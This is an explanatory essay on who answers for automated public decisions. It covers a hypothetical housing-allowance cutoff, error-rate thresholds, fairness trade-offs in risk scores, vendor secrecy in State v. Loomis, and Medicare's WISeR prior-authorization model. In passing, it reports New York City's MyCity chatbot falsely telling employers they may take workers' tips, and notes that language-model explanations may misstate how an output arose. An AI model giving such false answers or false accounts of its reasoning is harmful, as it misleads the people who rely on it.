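# Who is responsible when automated systems make public decisions without human oversight

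## Public decisions, automation and the meanings of responsibility

Governments and large companies use computer systems to decide who receives a benefit, whom an inspector visits and which posts stay online. In many of these systems, no person reviews the case before the decision takes effect. When such a decision is wrong, people disagree about who should answer for it: the agency that uses the system, the company that built it, the official whose name is on the decision letter, or nobody. Philosophers, lawyers and public administration researchers who study the question often mean different things by "responsible".

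An invented case helps distinguish these meanings. Ruth cleans offices and receives a housing allowance from her city. The city pays a company to run a program that compares the income each tenant declares with the wages that employers report to the tax office. If the reported figure is more than 10 percent above the declared one, the program stops the allowance and prints a letter. In December, Ruth's employer pays the January wages early because of the holidays, so the tax office records two months' pay for December. The program stops her allowance overnight, without any official looking at her file. By the time she reaches someone by phone, she is a month behind on the rent and her landlord has added a late fee.

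Someone ought to tell Ruth why the money stopped, and someone ought to restart it and change the program before next December. Someone also has to pay the late fee. Someone may deserve blame, but it is not obvious who. The engineer who wrote the comparison had never heard of early pay, the manager who signed the contract never saw the code, and the councillors who approved the budget wanted fewer overpayments, which they got. Explaining, repairing, paying and taking the blame may fall to four different people, and some of these responsibilities may fall to no one.

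The city can stop Ruth's allowance because it holds public power, the authority to decide people's rights, duties or benefits in the name of the community. The power stays public even when a vendor, a private company that builds or runs a system for a public body, does the work. A public-value decision ranks values the public shares, such as fairness, safety, privacy and cost, in a way that binds or affects people who did not choose it. Choosing the 10 percent margin was such a decision. At 2 percent, the city would recover more overpayments but cut off more people like Ruth; at 30 percent, it would do the reverse. No margin is technically correct, so whoever picked 10 percent had to weigh public money against the security of tenants, who had no say. A social media company also makes a public-value decision when it writes a rule on which posts to remove, though it does not formally hold public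 power.

An automated decision is one that a computer system produces without human judgement on the individual case. People made many judgements that contributed to what happened to Ruth, but they made them before the decision and without considering her case.

### Kinds of system

How much people decide beforehand, and how much they can check afterwards, depends on the system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments use into five types, separating types only where the difference matters to a public value such as accountability. Researchers have often failed to distinguish between these types. Of 91 much-cited papers on AI in government, 31 percent opened with one type of system and then studied another, and 41 percent drew conclusions broader than the system studied could support.

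Ruth's program is of the simplest type, hand-coded, in which people write every rule. Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, which determine who is eligible for public benefits, are also of this type. When these systems failed, the cause was typically a rule that programmers had coded wrongly or a policy whose meaning changed when it was translated into software. Whoever writes the rules now exercises the discretion that caseworkers once had. A human can still do a good deal afterwards by reading the rule, tracing the decision through it and correcting it. However, thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to follow, and a rule that looks neutral may not be neutral in effect. For example, Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment and so may exclude women on maternity leave.

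A learned model derives its rules from past cases. Suppose the city replaced its 10 percent margin with a model that had learned from old fraud files and gave each tenant a risk score. People would still choose the files, decide what counts as fraud and set the score at which payments stop, but the model would calculate how much weight to give each fact about a tenant. Sometimes an expert can read those weights. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact and turns the sum into a probability, so auditors can see which facts raise a score. They cannot see this in a large neural network, and can only test it from outside by feeding in cases and comparing the results. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore treat readable and unreadable models as separate types, "glass-box" and "black-box".

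Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of general text, and a company outside government usually trains them. The agency chooses the task and writes the instructions. It also has to test the model on the agency's own work, but may be tempted to rely on the provider's general test scores instead. New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to help business owners with local regulations without enough of this testing, and one of its answers falsely stated that employers may take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model will also produce an explanation of its output on request, but the explanation may not match what produced the output, so an official who passes it on to someone like Ruth may be giving her a false account.

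Agents are systems, usually language models with access to other software, that carry out many steps towards a goal. In Ruth's city an agent might spot the mismatch, query the tax office, suspend the allowance, write the letter and answer her reply. Officials would set the agent's goal and limits and could watch and interrupt it, but they might not find any single step in the log that was the decision. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, once a hand-coded chatbot, so that a language model can query state databases to deal with a citizen's request. Rystrøm and colleagues describe agents in government as still at an early stage.

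### Looking back and looking forward

In *Responsibility and AI*, a study for the Council of Europe, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2019) distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened and who answers for it. Forward-looking responsibility consists of duties, attached to a role or a task, to bring about good outcomes and prevent bad ones. Before Ruth's program launched, for example, somebody had a duty to test it on irregular pay dates, and somebody had a duty to make sure tenants would be warned before the money stopped.

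Yeung wants institutions that secure both. She criticizes the technology industry's voluntary codes of ethics because they set out what developers should do in their roles but tend to omit who is to blame when things go wrong, and they include no duty to compensate. Engineers could have followed such a code throughout their work on Ruth's program and still left her with the late fee.

Blame has stricter conditions than the other ways of answering for the past. A person is culpable, or open to blame, if they acted wrongly with enough knowledge and control. Yeung, following the philosopher Gary Watson, explains that control is required because holding people accountable exposes them to sanctions, and it is unfair to sanction someone for what they could not have avoided. By that test the engineer is probably not culpable, but a manager who launched the system despite having read a pilot report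 about early December wages would be.

If there was no such manager, there may be no culprit. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn produce cases like this. Such a case is called a responsibility gap, meaning a harm or wrong for which someone should answer but no person or body can fittingly be held to account. A missing culprit is not enough for a gap in this full sense, because Ruth might still get her explanation and her money from people who did nothing blameworthy.

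Public accountability is the duty of those who hold public power to explain and justify their decisions to a public forum that can question and sanction them. Yeung divides accountability into four parts: setting standards, obtaining the account, judging it, and deciding what consequences should follow. In Ruth's city, the standards are the housing rules. A council committee might summon the head of housing, hear why the program treated early wages as undeclared income, judge the explanation inadequate, and order a change. The head of housing owes that account even if she took the post in January and had never heard of the program, because officials act on behalf of citizens and draw their power from them.

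Liability is a legal duty to bear a cost or a penalty. Courts, unlike moral philosophers, have to reach a final answer. Yeung argues that the law has generally taken more account of victims' interests, while philosophers have concentrated on whether the person who acted deserves blame. She also distinguishes violations of human rights from tangible harm to health, property or the environment, since either can occur without the other. In 2016 Facebook removed the well-known photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing napalm in the Vietnam War because it broke the site's rule on nudity. Yeung reads this as a violation of freedom of expression that did no substantial tangible harm, though her reading is open to dispute because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not companies. A self-driving car that injures a wild animal does tangible harm without violating any human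 right, whereas killing a pedestrian is both a harm and a violation.

Ruth's late fee is a loss of money, which is closest to the tangible kind of loss. Whether the city or the vendor must cover it depends on which of several liability rules her legal system applies. The city may also have violated a right, perhaps by cutting her off without a hearing, and this is worth establishing separately. Lawyers widely treat responsibility for human rights violations as strict, meaning that violators are responsible even without proof of fault. Under that standard, the engineer's ignorance and the manager's good intentions would not excuse the city.

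A remedy is whatever corrects the wrong for the affected person, whether a reversed decision, compensation or an official finding. Blame and remedy can each occur without the other. The city might dismiss the manager and leave Ruth in debt, or repay her in full although nobody was at fault. An explanation may not be what Ruth wants most. Yeung points out that people whom a system has treated worse than others may care more about getting the same treatment than about hearing why. Many people will never seek a remedy, because one month's allowance is seldom worth a lawsuit. If the program did the same to four thousand tenants, the total loss could be large without any single tenant having lost enough to bring it to light.

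### Yeung's statement of the problem

Social media companies maintain that they cannot fully check what appears on their platforms because there is too much for any human staff to review. Yeung replies that letting automation run "without comprehensive human oversight" threatens to create "a serious responsibility gap", in which the large technology companies take the benefits of their platforms "without the concomitant burdens". Her objection is about reciprocity. Those who profit from a system should bear the burdens it places on other people, and a company that does not is taking something from the public without justification.

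This gap differs in kind from the one Matthias described, though Yeung presents it as a more recent version of his idea. The companies in her example are easy to identify and well able to pay, but they decline the burden. A legislature could in principle impose it on them.

The other passage concerns what Yeung calls the hidden privatisation of decisions about public values. Developers build a system to do one narrow task well, and it is then used in a setting where several values matter. Her example is software that predicts whether a convicted person seeking release will reoffend. Criminal justice has to serve several values, but the designers of these scoring systems had so far optimised only for public protection. The public typically gets no real chance to take part in these choices. Yeung wants them settled by democratic deliberation rather than left to "private providers motivated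 by commercial self-interest". Ruth's 10 percent is a small example, if the vendor's engineers picked the figure and nobody at the city asked about it.

The final version of the study differs slightly from the November 2018 draft, *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)* (Yeung, 2018). The sentence about the responsibility gap is the same, but Yeung made a stronger claim in the passage on privatisation. In the draft, systems reflect their developers' priorities where they "interface directly with the public"; in the final version, they "invariably" reflect those priorities. She also changed the description of the people without a say from "the public" to "citizens and other affected groups and organisations".

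"Invariably" is a strong word for an argument that rests mainly on one example from criminal justice, and neither passage includes measurements. The sentence about the gap also concerns companies that run their own platforms, whereas a city that buys a program already has a duty to explain to the public how it uses it. Since that duty exists, the greater danger is that the city will shift responsibility to the vendor and the vendor will cite the contract to avoid it.

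### How widely governments use AI

Nobody has a good count of the decisions that governments automate, and the best official figures cover a broader category, uses of AI. In April 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses reported by 56 federal agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

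The list includes chatbots and tools that summarise documents, so many of the listed systems make no decisions about people, while a single one could in principle decide a great many cases. The list is also incomplete, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempted the Department of Defense and did not ask agencies to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial products individually. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the doubling probably reflected new uses, better reporting and a sharp rise in the number NASA reported.

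Most governments do not have to publish even that much. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. It found that 58 percent had some law or policy on the transparency of AI, but only 18 percent required disclosure of the government's own systems, the weakest result on any indicator in the index. The 18 percent measures whether disclosure is required, not whether governments actually disclose. The Netherlands, one of the exceptions the report highlights, keeps a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use, where someone in Ruth's position could look for the program that stopped her allowance.

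## How technical choices settle questions of public value

Ruth could learn from such a register that the program exists, but a number inside the program put her behind on the rent. Whoever picked 10 percent may have thought of it as a technical setting. People who build automated systems make decisions about public value in this way when they choose the outcome to predict, the data that stand for it, the mistake to avoid, the threshold at which the system acts, and what happens to people if no official intervenes.

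### What to predict

Suppose Ruth's city wants a learned model to pick tenants for review. The model could predict deliberate fraud, any overpayment (including honest mistakes), or how much money the city would recover. If it predicts the amount recovered, inspectors will mostly visit tenants with large allowances, who tend to have large families. The city could also search the same records for tenants who receive too little, but a model built to recover money will not find them. The choice depends on how much the city values saving money compared with paying every tenant the right amount.

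Yeung criticizes reoffending scores for serving only public protection. She does not list the values they leave out, but liberty, proportionate punishment and rehabilitation are obvious candidates, and none of them has a numerical measure. A score could predict crime more accurately than a parole board and still be a poor way to decide parole, because the board also has to consider whether the prisoner has served long enough.

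Scoring only danger is reasonable when a board weighs the other considerations. But if the score alone determines release, its designers have already decided that public protection outranks everything else. The choice to predict can also narrow what officials do next. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that prediction suits locking people up better than rehabilitating them, and that officials who forecast which defendants will miss a court date neglect ways of helping them attend.

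### The data that stand for it

Developers rarely have data on the outcome they want to predict. No police force has a full record of who committed crimes, so developers use arrests instead. Yeung and Harkens (2023) examine one such model, HART, in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*. Police in Durham, England, used HART to help decide which arrested people could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Its developers said it predicted whether someone would commit an offence within two years, but they had built it from arrest data. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and people are often arrested without being convicted. Yeung and Harkens say the model should at least have been called an arrest predictor.

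If police patrol one district more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests on record for the same behaviour. A model trained on those records will score them as more dangerous, which threatens equal treatment. English law also requires public bodies to base decisions only on relevant considerations, and Yeung and Harkens argue that the likelihood of re-arrest could not lawfully be the sole ground for holding someone in custody.

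*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that the usual tests will not reveal the mismatch because they compare a model's predictions with the stand-in, so a model can pass them and still be wrong about the thing itself. In child welfare, one of the paper's examples, critics ask whether models simply flag families who have more contact with social services. According to Wang and colleagues, Allegheny County's family score has this weakness because it draws on records of public assistance. Families who pay for private therapy leave no such records.

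At the county's community meetings about the score, presenters addressed privacy, saying that the score used only data the county already collected and owned. Researchers had documented a challenge from affected families, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found no official document showing that the designers had received, considered or rejected it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites earlier research which concluded that the developers' design decisions were in effect policy choices made outside democratic oversight.

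### The mistake to avoid

A fraud model can flag an honest claimant (a false positive) or miss a fraudulent one (a false negative). Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so the builder has to decide how to balance protecting honest people against protecting the public or its money.

The right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on the consequences of each. Yeung and Harkens give the example of an app that checks skin for cancer at home. It should lean towards false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a visit to the doctor, while a missed cancer can kill. In criminal trials, the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt leans the other way. It lets some guilty people go free, which European legal systems accept to avoid convicting the innocent.

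HART was designed to err on the side of overestimating risk. Sheena Urwin, then head of criminal justice at Durham Constabulary, said the worst error would be to forecast a low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* reports that the developers consulted the force and built a model that was 98 percent accurate at avoiding that error, but around 63 percent accurate overall. Only people scored as moderate risk could join the rehabilitation programme, so anyone wrongly scored as high risk lost a chance to avoid a criminal record.

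Before statisticians could build the Philadelphia probation department's model, which sorts people on probation by their risk of serious crime, officials had to decide how much worse it was to miss a dangerous person than to supervise a harmless one closely. They settled on 2.6 times worse, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013). Geoffrey Barnes, one of the researchers, insisted that this decision was "not the job of the team's statisticians", because the agency's leaders would have to live with the errors.

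The same department chose a ratio of 10 to 1 for forecasts of murder, which counts a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009) shows how such a ratio fixes a threshold. At 10 to 1, the expected harms of the two errors are equal when the chance of murder is 1 in 11, so the department should treat anyone above about 9 percent as high risk. According to the same letter, the murder model would match a policy of treating everyone as low risk only if a miss were 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At the department's ratio, that policy would have done less harm, by that measure, than using the model.

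Ratios like these produce many false alarms. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) used 8 to 1 for forecasts of violence. In one test, the model missed 1,527 violent people and wrongly flagged 11,246 others. About 85 percent of its forecasts of violence were wrong, an expected result of the ratio.

Researchers who forecast missed court dates provisionally counted a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss, partly because it might be illegal to monitor people whom no court had yet convicted. Their paper, *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014), also warns that common statistical software weights both errors equally by default. An analyst who keeps that default has chosen a ratio of 1 to 1, usually against the wishes of the people who will use the forecasts or be affected by them.

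### One threshold in numbers

Most agencies never write down a ratio, but a reader can calculate the one that a threshold implies. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 claimants, 2,000 are committing fraud and 98,000 are honest. The agency can choose a strict threshold, which catches 50 percent of the fraud and flags 2 percent of honest claimants, or a loose one, which catches 80 percent and flags 10 percent.

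| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| Honest people among those flagged | 66% | 86% |

The loose setting finds 600 more frauds than the strict one but also flags 7,840 more honest people, about 13 for each extra fraud. Choosing it makes sense only if a false accusation is less than a thirteenth as bad as a missed fraud. If reviewing the extra 8,440 cases costs money, a false accusation has to be even less bad than that.

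The strict threshold finds 1,000 frauds but also accuses 1,960 honest people, so it is better than flagging nobody only if a false accusation is less than about half as bad as a missed fraud. An agency that prefers the strict threshold to both alternatives therefore treats a false accusation as between a thirteenth and a half as bad as a missed fraud, whether or not anyone there has thought about it.

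A ratio of thirteen to one can be reasonable, depending on what a flag leads to. Many people would accept it if an official spends ten minutes comparing two records and the claimant never notices, but few would accept it if the claimant is interviewed under caution.

### What happens when nobody intervenes

Who bears the burden of a flag therefore depends on the default. If payments continue until an official has checked the case, the agency loses money during any delay. If payments stop until the claimant proves the flag wrong, 9,800 honest people lose their income while they wait under the loose threshold. Deciding who should bear the loss while a case is uncertain is a value judgment, and the builder may make it with a single line of code, which in Ruth's program stopped the allowance.

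Britain's tax authority cut child benefit for about 23,000 families because faulty data suggested they had emigrated. The authority had dropped a check against payroll records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. The National Audit Office found that the authority had not adequately considered the effect on families, according to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reported that the auditors approved of the search for new methods but said staffing problems had contributed to the errors. Stopping payment by default is especially dangerous when there are few experienced staff, because wrong decisions stand for longer.

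### Who approved the rate

Someone at the agency in the example should be able to say who decided that catching one more fraud justified thirteen false accusations. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes public officials as agents who use delegated authority within mandates set by law. On that view, an official with a mandate has to approve the rate, and merely entering the number does not give an analyst or a vendor's engineer that mandate.

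Philadelphia's officials did approve theirs, but they seem to be unusual. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) found that most justice systems take no explicit position on which error is worse, or by how much. Agencies commission validation studies to show that a tool works, and these studies typically report overall accuracy. One study of a youth assessment in Hennepin County, Minnesota, did not mention false positives or false negatives. Thresholds elsewhere are no better explained. A method for deriving them from how bad each kind of error is has existed since 1975, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) found that practitioners have generally not used it. Many recommend a cut-off of one half, and the documentation for one cut-off of 0.017 gave no reason for it.

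Legislatures can set such numbers. The US Congress has set a threshold for errors in food-stamp payments. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026), the Department of Agriculture says almost 11 percent of payments contain errors, nearly double that threshold. The threshold applies only to payment errors, so it does not limit how many honest people an agency may accuse.

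The figures needed to judge a rate can be hard to get. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that in October 2026 a British member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation and what share of those referrals had been upheld. The Department for Work and Pensions replied that it did not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave no figures on outcomes. It put benefit fraud at 2.2 percent, close to the 2 percent in the example, without specifying whether it meant claims or money. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A review is much milder than an accusation, but having staff decide each case does not determine how many honest claimants have to go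 through a review.

### Fairness between groups

A single threshold can also produce more mistakes for one group than another, and a builder who wants to prevent this has to choose between meanings of "fair". The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a reoffending score sold by the company Northpointe. Journalists at ProPublica correctly found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe answered, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of the people who received it went on to reoffend.

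Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to be. Four quantities in any group are tied together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate (p) is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

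In data from Broward County, Florida, the reoffending rates, or base rates, were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If a high-risk label were right 60 percent of the time in both groups and the score missed 40 percent of reoffenders in both, the false positive rate would be about 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. With the other two measures equal across groups, the false positive rates could match only if the base rates were equal or the predictions were perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result for scores used without a threshold, and also shows that giving both groups the same average score conflicts with the other measures when base rates differ.

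Mathematics cannot determine which fairness measure to give up. A judge wants a high score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a high score. The base rates are also open to question because they count recorded reoffending, which depends partly on whom the police arrest. An earlier choice of data can therefore create some of the difference between groups that later makes the measures conflict.

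### Whether a written threshold is better than habit

Officials made these trade-offs long before they had computers. A caseworker who checked some tenants and trusted others was applying a threshold that nobody could have stated. Barnes argues that Philadelphia's model is fairer than leaving supervision to a probation officer who might dislike someone, because it puts people with the same data through the same process. Wang and colleagues, who oppose most systems of this kind, acknowledge that human judgement can be noisy and biased, and that officials can use it without stating even a vague goal.

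This reply is largely right that writing a threshold down lets people inspect it. Nobody could have worked out the thirteen-to-one ratio from a caseworker's habits. But people can inspect only what an agency discloses. Yeung and Harkens report that London's police used a "complex scoring system" to rank suspected gang members and never published how it weighted the facts. More is known about HART than about most such systems because Urwin wrote a master's thesis on it and put it online.

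Publishing a threshold may also do little to explain the score it is applied to. Philadelphia's ratio of 2.6 is easy to read, but the model behind it contains about 8.74 million decision points. The same threshold can have different effects in different places. Wang and colleagues describe a pre-trial score used in American jurisdictions where violent reoffending was sometimes less than a tenth as common as in the data the score was based on, so too many people were detained. Because a threshold is applied consistently, a harsh one affects every claimant, not just the clients of one harsh caseworker.

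Opening every number to public challenge would be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years and involved processing 700,000 comments. No city could do that each time it retrained a model, but a city could still publish the error rates and name the official who approved them. Readers could then repeat the calculation above.

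Some critics think that better-chosen numbers would not help. Wang and colleagues regard decisions based on machine-learned predictions about individuals as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them. Tafani, in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, wants them banned because she thinks they do not work and no design choice can fix them. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. People without legal training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, but people Philadelphia's model labelled high risk were 13 times more likely than the rest to commit a serious new offence. A ban on prediction would also leave many of these choices in place, including the choice of 10 percent in Ruth's program, which makes no predictions.

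## How public choices pass to private companies

Ruth's city bought a program that came with the 10 percent margin, and may never have decided to let a company choose it. Governments also hand over choices openly, by paying a firm to run part of a public programme. Social media companies decide what people may post because they own the sites, so no government had to hand them that choice.

### Buying a system

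A purchase usually begins with a tender, a notice in which the agency describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. Ruth's city might have asked for software that connects to the tax office, cuts overpayments by a fifth and costs less than a set amount. The city doesn't have to state in the tender how many honest tenants it is willing to cut off. A vendor that already sells its program to other cities would offer it with the usual settings, and the officials comparing bids would look at prices, references and a demonstration.

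The contract might then treat the software as delivered once it has run for a month without crashing. Vendors often keep ownership of the code, and some contracts forbid the agency to show it to outsiders. If the city later wants a wider margin, or a week's warning before payments stop, it has to pay the vendor's price for the change. After a few years, the caseworkers who once compared incomes by hand may have left, and the files may exist only in the vendor's format. By then, switching to a competitor costs so much that the city cannot credibly threaten to do it, a situation procurement specialists call vendor lock-in.

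Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that US agencies let policy be made through this process without the usual scrutiny. An agency that adopts a policy normally has to give reasons for it and often has to invite public comment. When it buys a machine-learning system, it follows purchasing rules instead, which are mainly about price and fair competition between bidders. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat a design choice that settles policy as policy, wherever it was made. That would cover Ruth's margin, though an agency would still need someone who can recognise which of a program's many settings matter.

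Outsiders have trouble finding out what an agency bought. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 US states, asking what policy judgements six predictive programs contained. In almost every case, they could not learn this from the replies. Trade secrecy was part of the reason, but some agencies also had no records to give, because nobody had written the choices down or because the vendor had never handed the documents over. Officials at those agencies may have known little more than the researchers did.

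Governments are buying more of these systems. In Britain, *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026) counts over 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and puts the growth in their total value at more than 800 percent between 2018 and 2025. Some arrangements may never reach a tender, which would at least leave a document stating what the government wanted. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials at the UK's technology department call their partnerships with AI vendors "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to scale the tools up, not just use them off the shelf.

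### A secret formula in court

The best-known legal test of a vendor's secrecy is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis, charged over a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to the lesser offences of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it weighted the facts about him. Loomis argued that this denied him due process.

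The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the information behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to carry written warnings, including that the company keeps its method of calculating risk secret.

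Checking the inputs would have let Loomis catch an arrest that was not his, but not object that the formula gave too much weight to a real one. Ruth would be in the same position, because the tax office's figure for December was correct and the program used it wrongly. The warnings do not help much either, because a judge who reads them learns to be cautious but not whether the score in front of her is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

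The ruling in *Loomis* depends on a judge who is free to disregard the score, though it is sometimes cited as if it had approved government by secret formula. A program that stops payments by itself has no such judge. A state can also avoid the secrecy by refusing to buy a sentencing tool unless the vendor agrees to open it to courts and auditors, under a confidentiality order if necessary.

### Medicare's WISeR model

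In Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65 or with disabilities, a government agency has handed private companies the individual decisions as well as the software. Doctors in Original Medicare, the traditional form of the programme, mostly treat patients first and send the claim afterwards. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring advance checks on some treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which CMS regards as prone to fraud or overuse. Roughly 6.4 million people could be affected, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). CMS plans to run the scheme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, until the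 end of 2031.

CMS chose one technology company for each state. A doctor who wants to give a spinal injection can ask the company for approval first, known as prior authorization, or treat the patient and submit a claim, which the company reviews before Medicare pays. Either way, the company checks the patient's records against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Software can therefore approve a request on its own, and a refusal is also effectively automated if the clinician merely accepts whatever the software recommends.

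The company's answer then goes to a Medicare Administrative Contractor, one of the regional firms that process Medicare's bills, which must follow it. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that this arrangement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the technology companies. The health department, which oversees CMS, had argued that its models were voluntary and that the coverage rules had not changed. GAO replied that only the companies had volunteered. Doctors in the six states cannot avoid the review, and a new decision-maker may reach different results even when applying the same rules.

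The regional contractors that lost this authority are health insurers, so private companies were already making these decisions before WISeR. CMS moved the decisions from firms that it pays for the cost of reviewing claims to firms that it pays when claims are not made.

### What a refusal earns

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) explains how the company's payment is calculated. CMS counts the refusals that neither a new request nor an appeal has reversed, and multiplies them by the average amount Medicare paid for such treatment in that region over the previous year. It then deducts the share of claims that the regional contractors used to refuse, and pays the company a percentage of the rest, up to 20 percent according to Terzo.

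Suppose the average claim is $1,000, the contractors used to refuse 3 percent of claims, and the company's share is 20 percent. The company earns $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.20, or $194, for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval.

CMS built in several protections against needless refusals. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each review. The company can collect payment only once for the same patient, treatment and doctor within 120 days. If someone wins an appeal, CMS takes the payment back. CMS also audits decisions, lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, and can expel a company from the programme.

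The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records on the programme and received about 1,000 pages. From these, EFF (2026) reports that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In the example, a company with 1,000 standing refusals earns $194,000. If it wrongly refused another 200 requests, nobody contested them and CMS applied the full 10 percent cut, it would earn $209,520. Leaving aside costs and the risk of expulsion, any company that increased its standing refusals by more than about 11 percent would earn more even after the maximum cut.

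Much therefore depends on how often patients and doctors contest a refusal. Terzo links to figures from Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, where insurers have long required prior authorization. In 2024, four in five appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded, but nine in ten refusals were never appealed. CMS's formula counts an uncontested refusal as a saving, even if the patient could have overturned it. WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions, which are easier to use than a formal appeal and may lead to more refusals being contested, but the available figures do not show how many more.

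### What has happened so far

In Texas, the company approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The approval rate in Medicare Advantage often exceeds 90 percent, but the comparison is rough because CMS chose treatments it considered suspect for WISeR and hoped for a lower approval rate. An approval rate alone also cannot show whether the company refused the right requests.

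Counts of refusals are less reliable. EFF says two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo, working from the same release of records, gives 5,944 for two companies over three months. EFF also found that Virtix Health, the company for Washington, refused more requests than it approved. In June, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for the number of approvals, refusals and appeals in each state, the minimum needed to judge the programme.

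The evidence of delay is stronger. Companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request in the records went unanswered for 83 days. Senator Cantwell's office, which opposes WISeR, reported data from the University of Washington's hospitals showing that in April, replies were taking 15 to 20 days and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had for years driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for his injections. He told Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, that he learned he now needed approval only when he arrived, and had to make the trip again.

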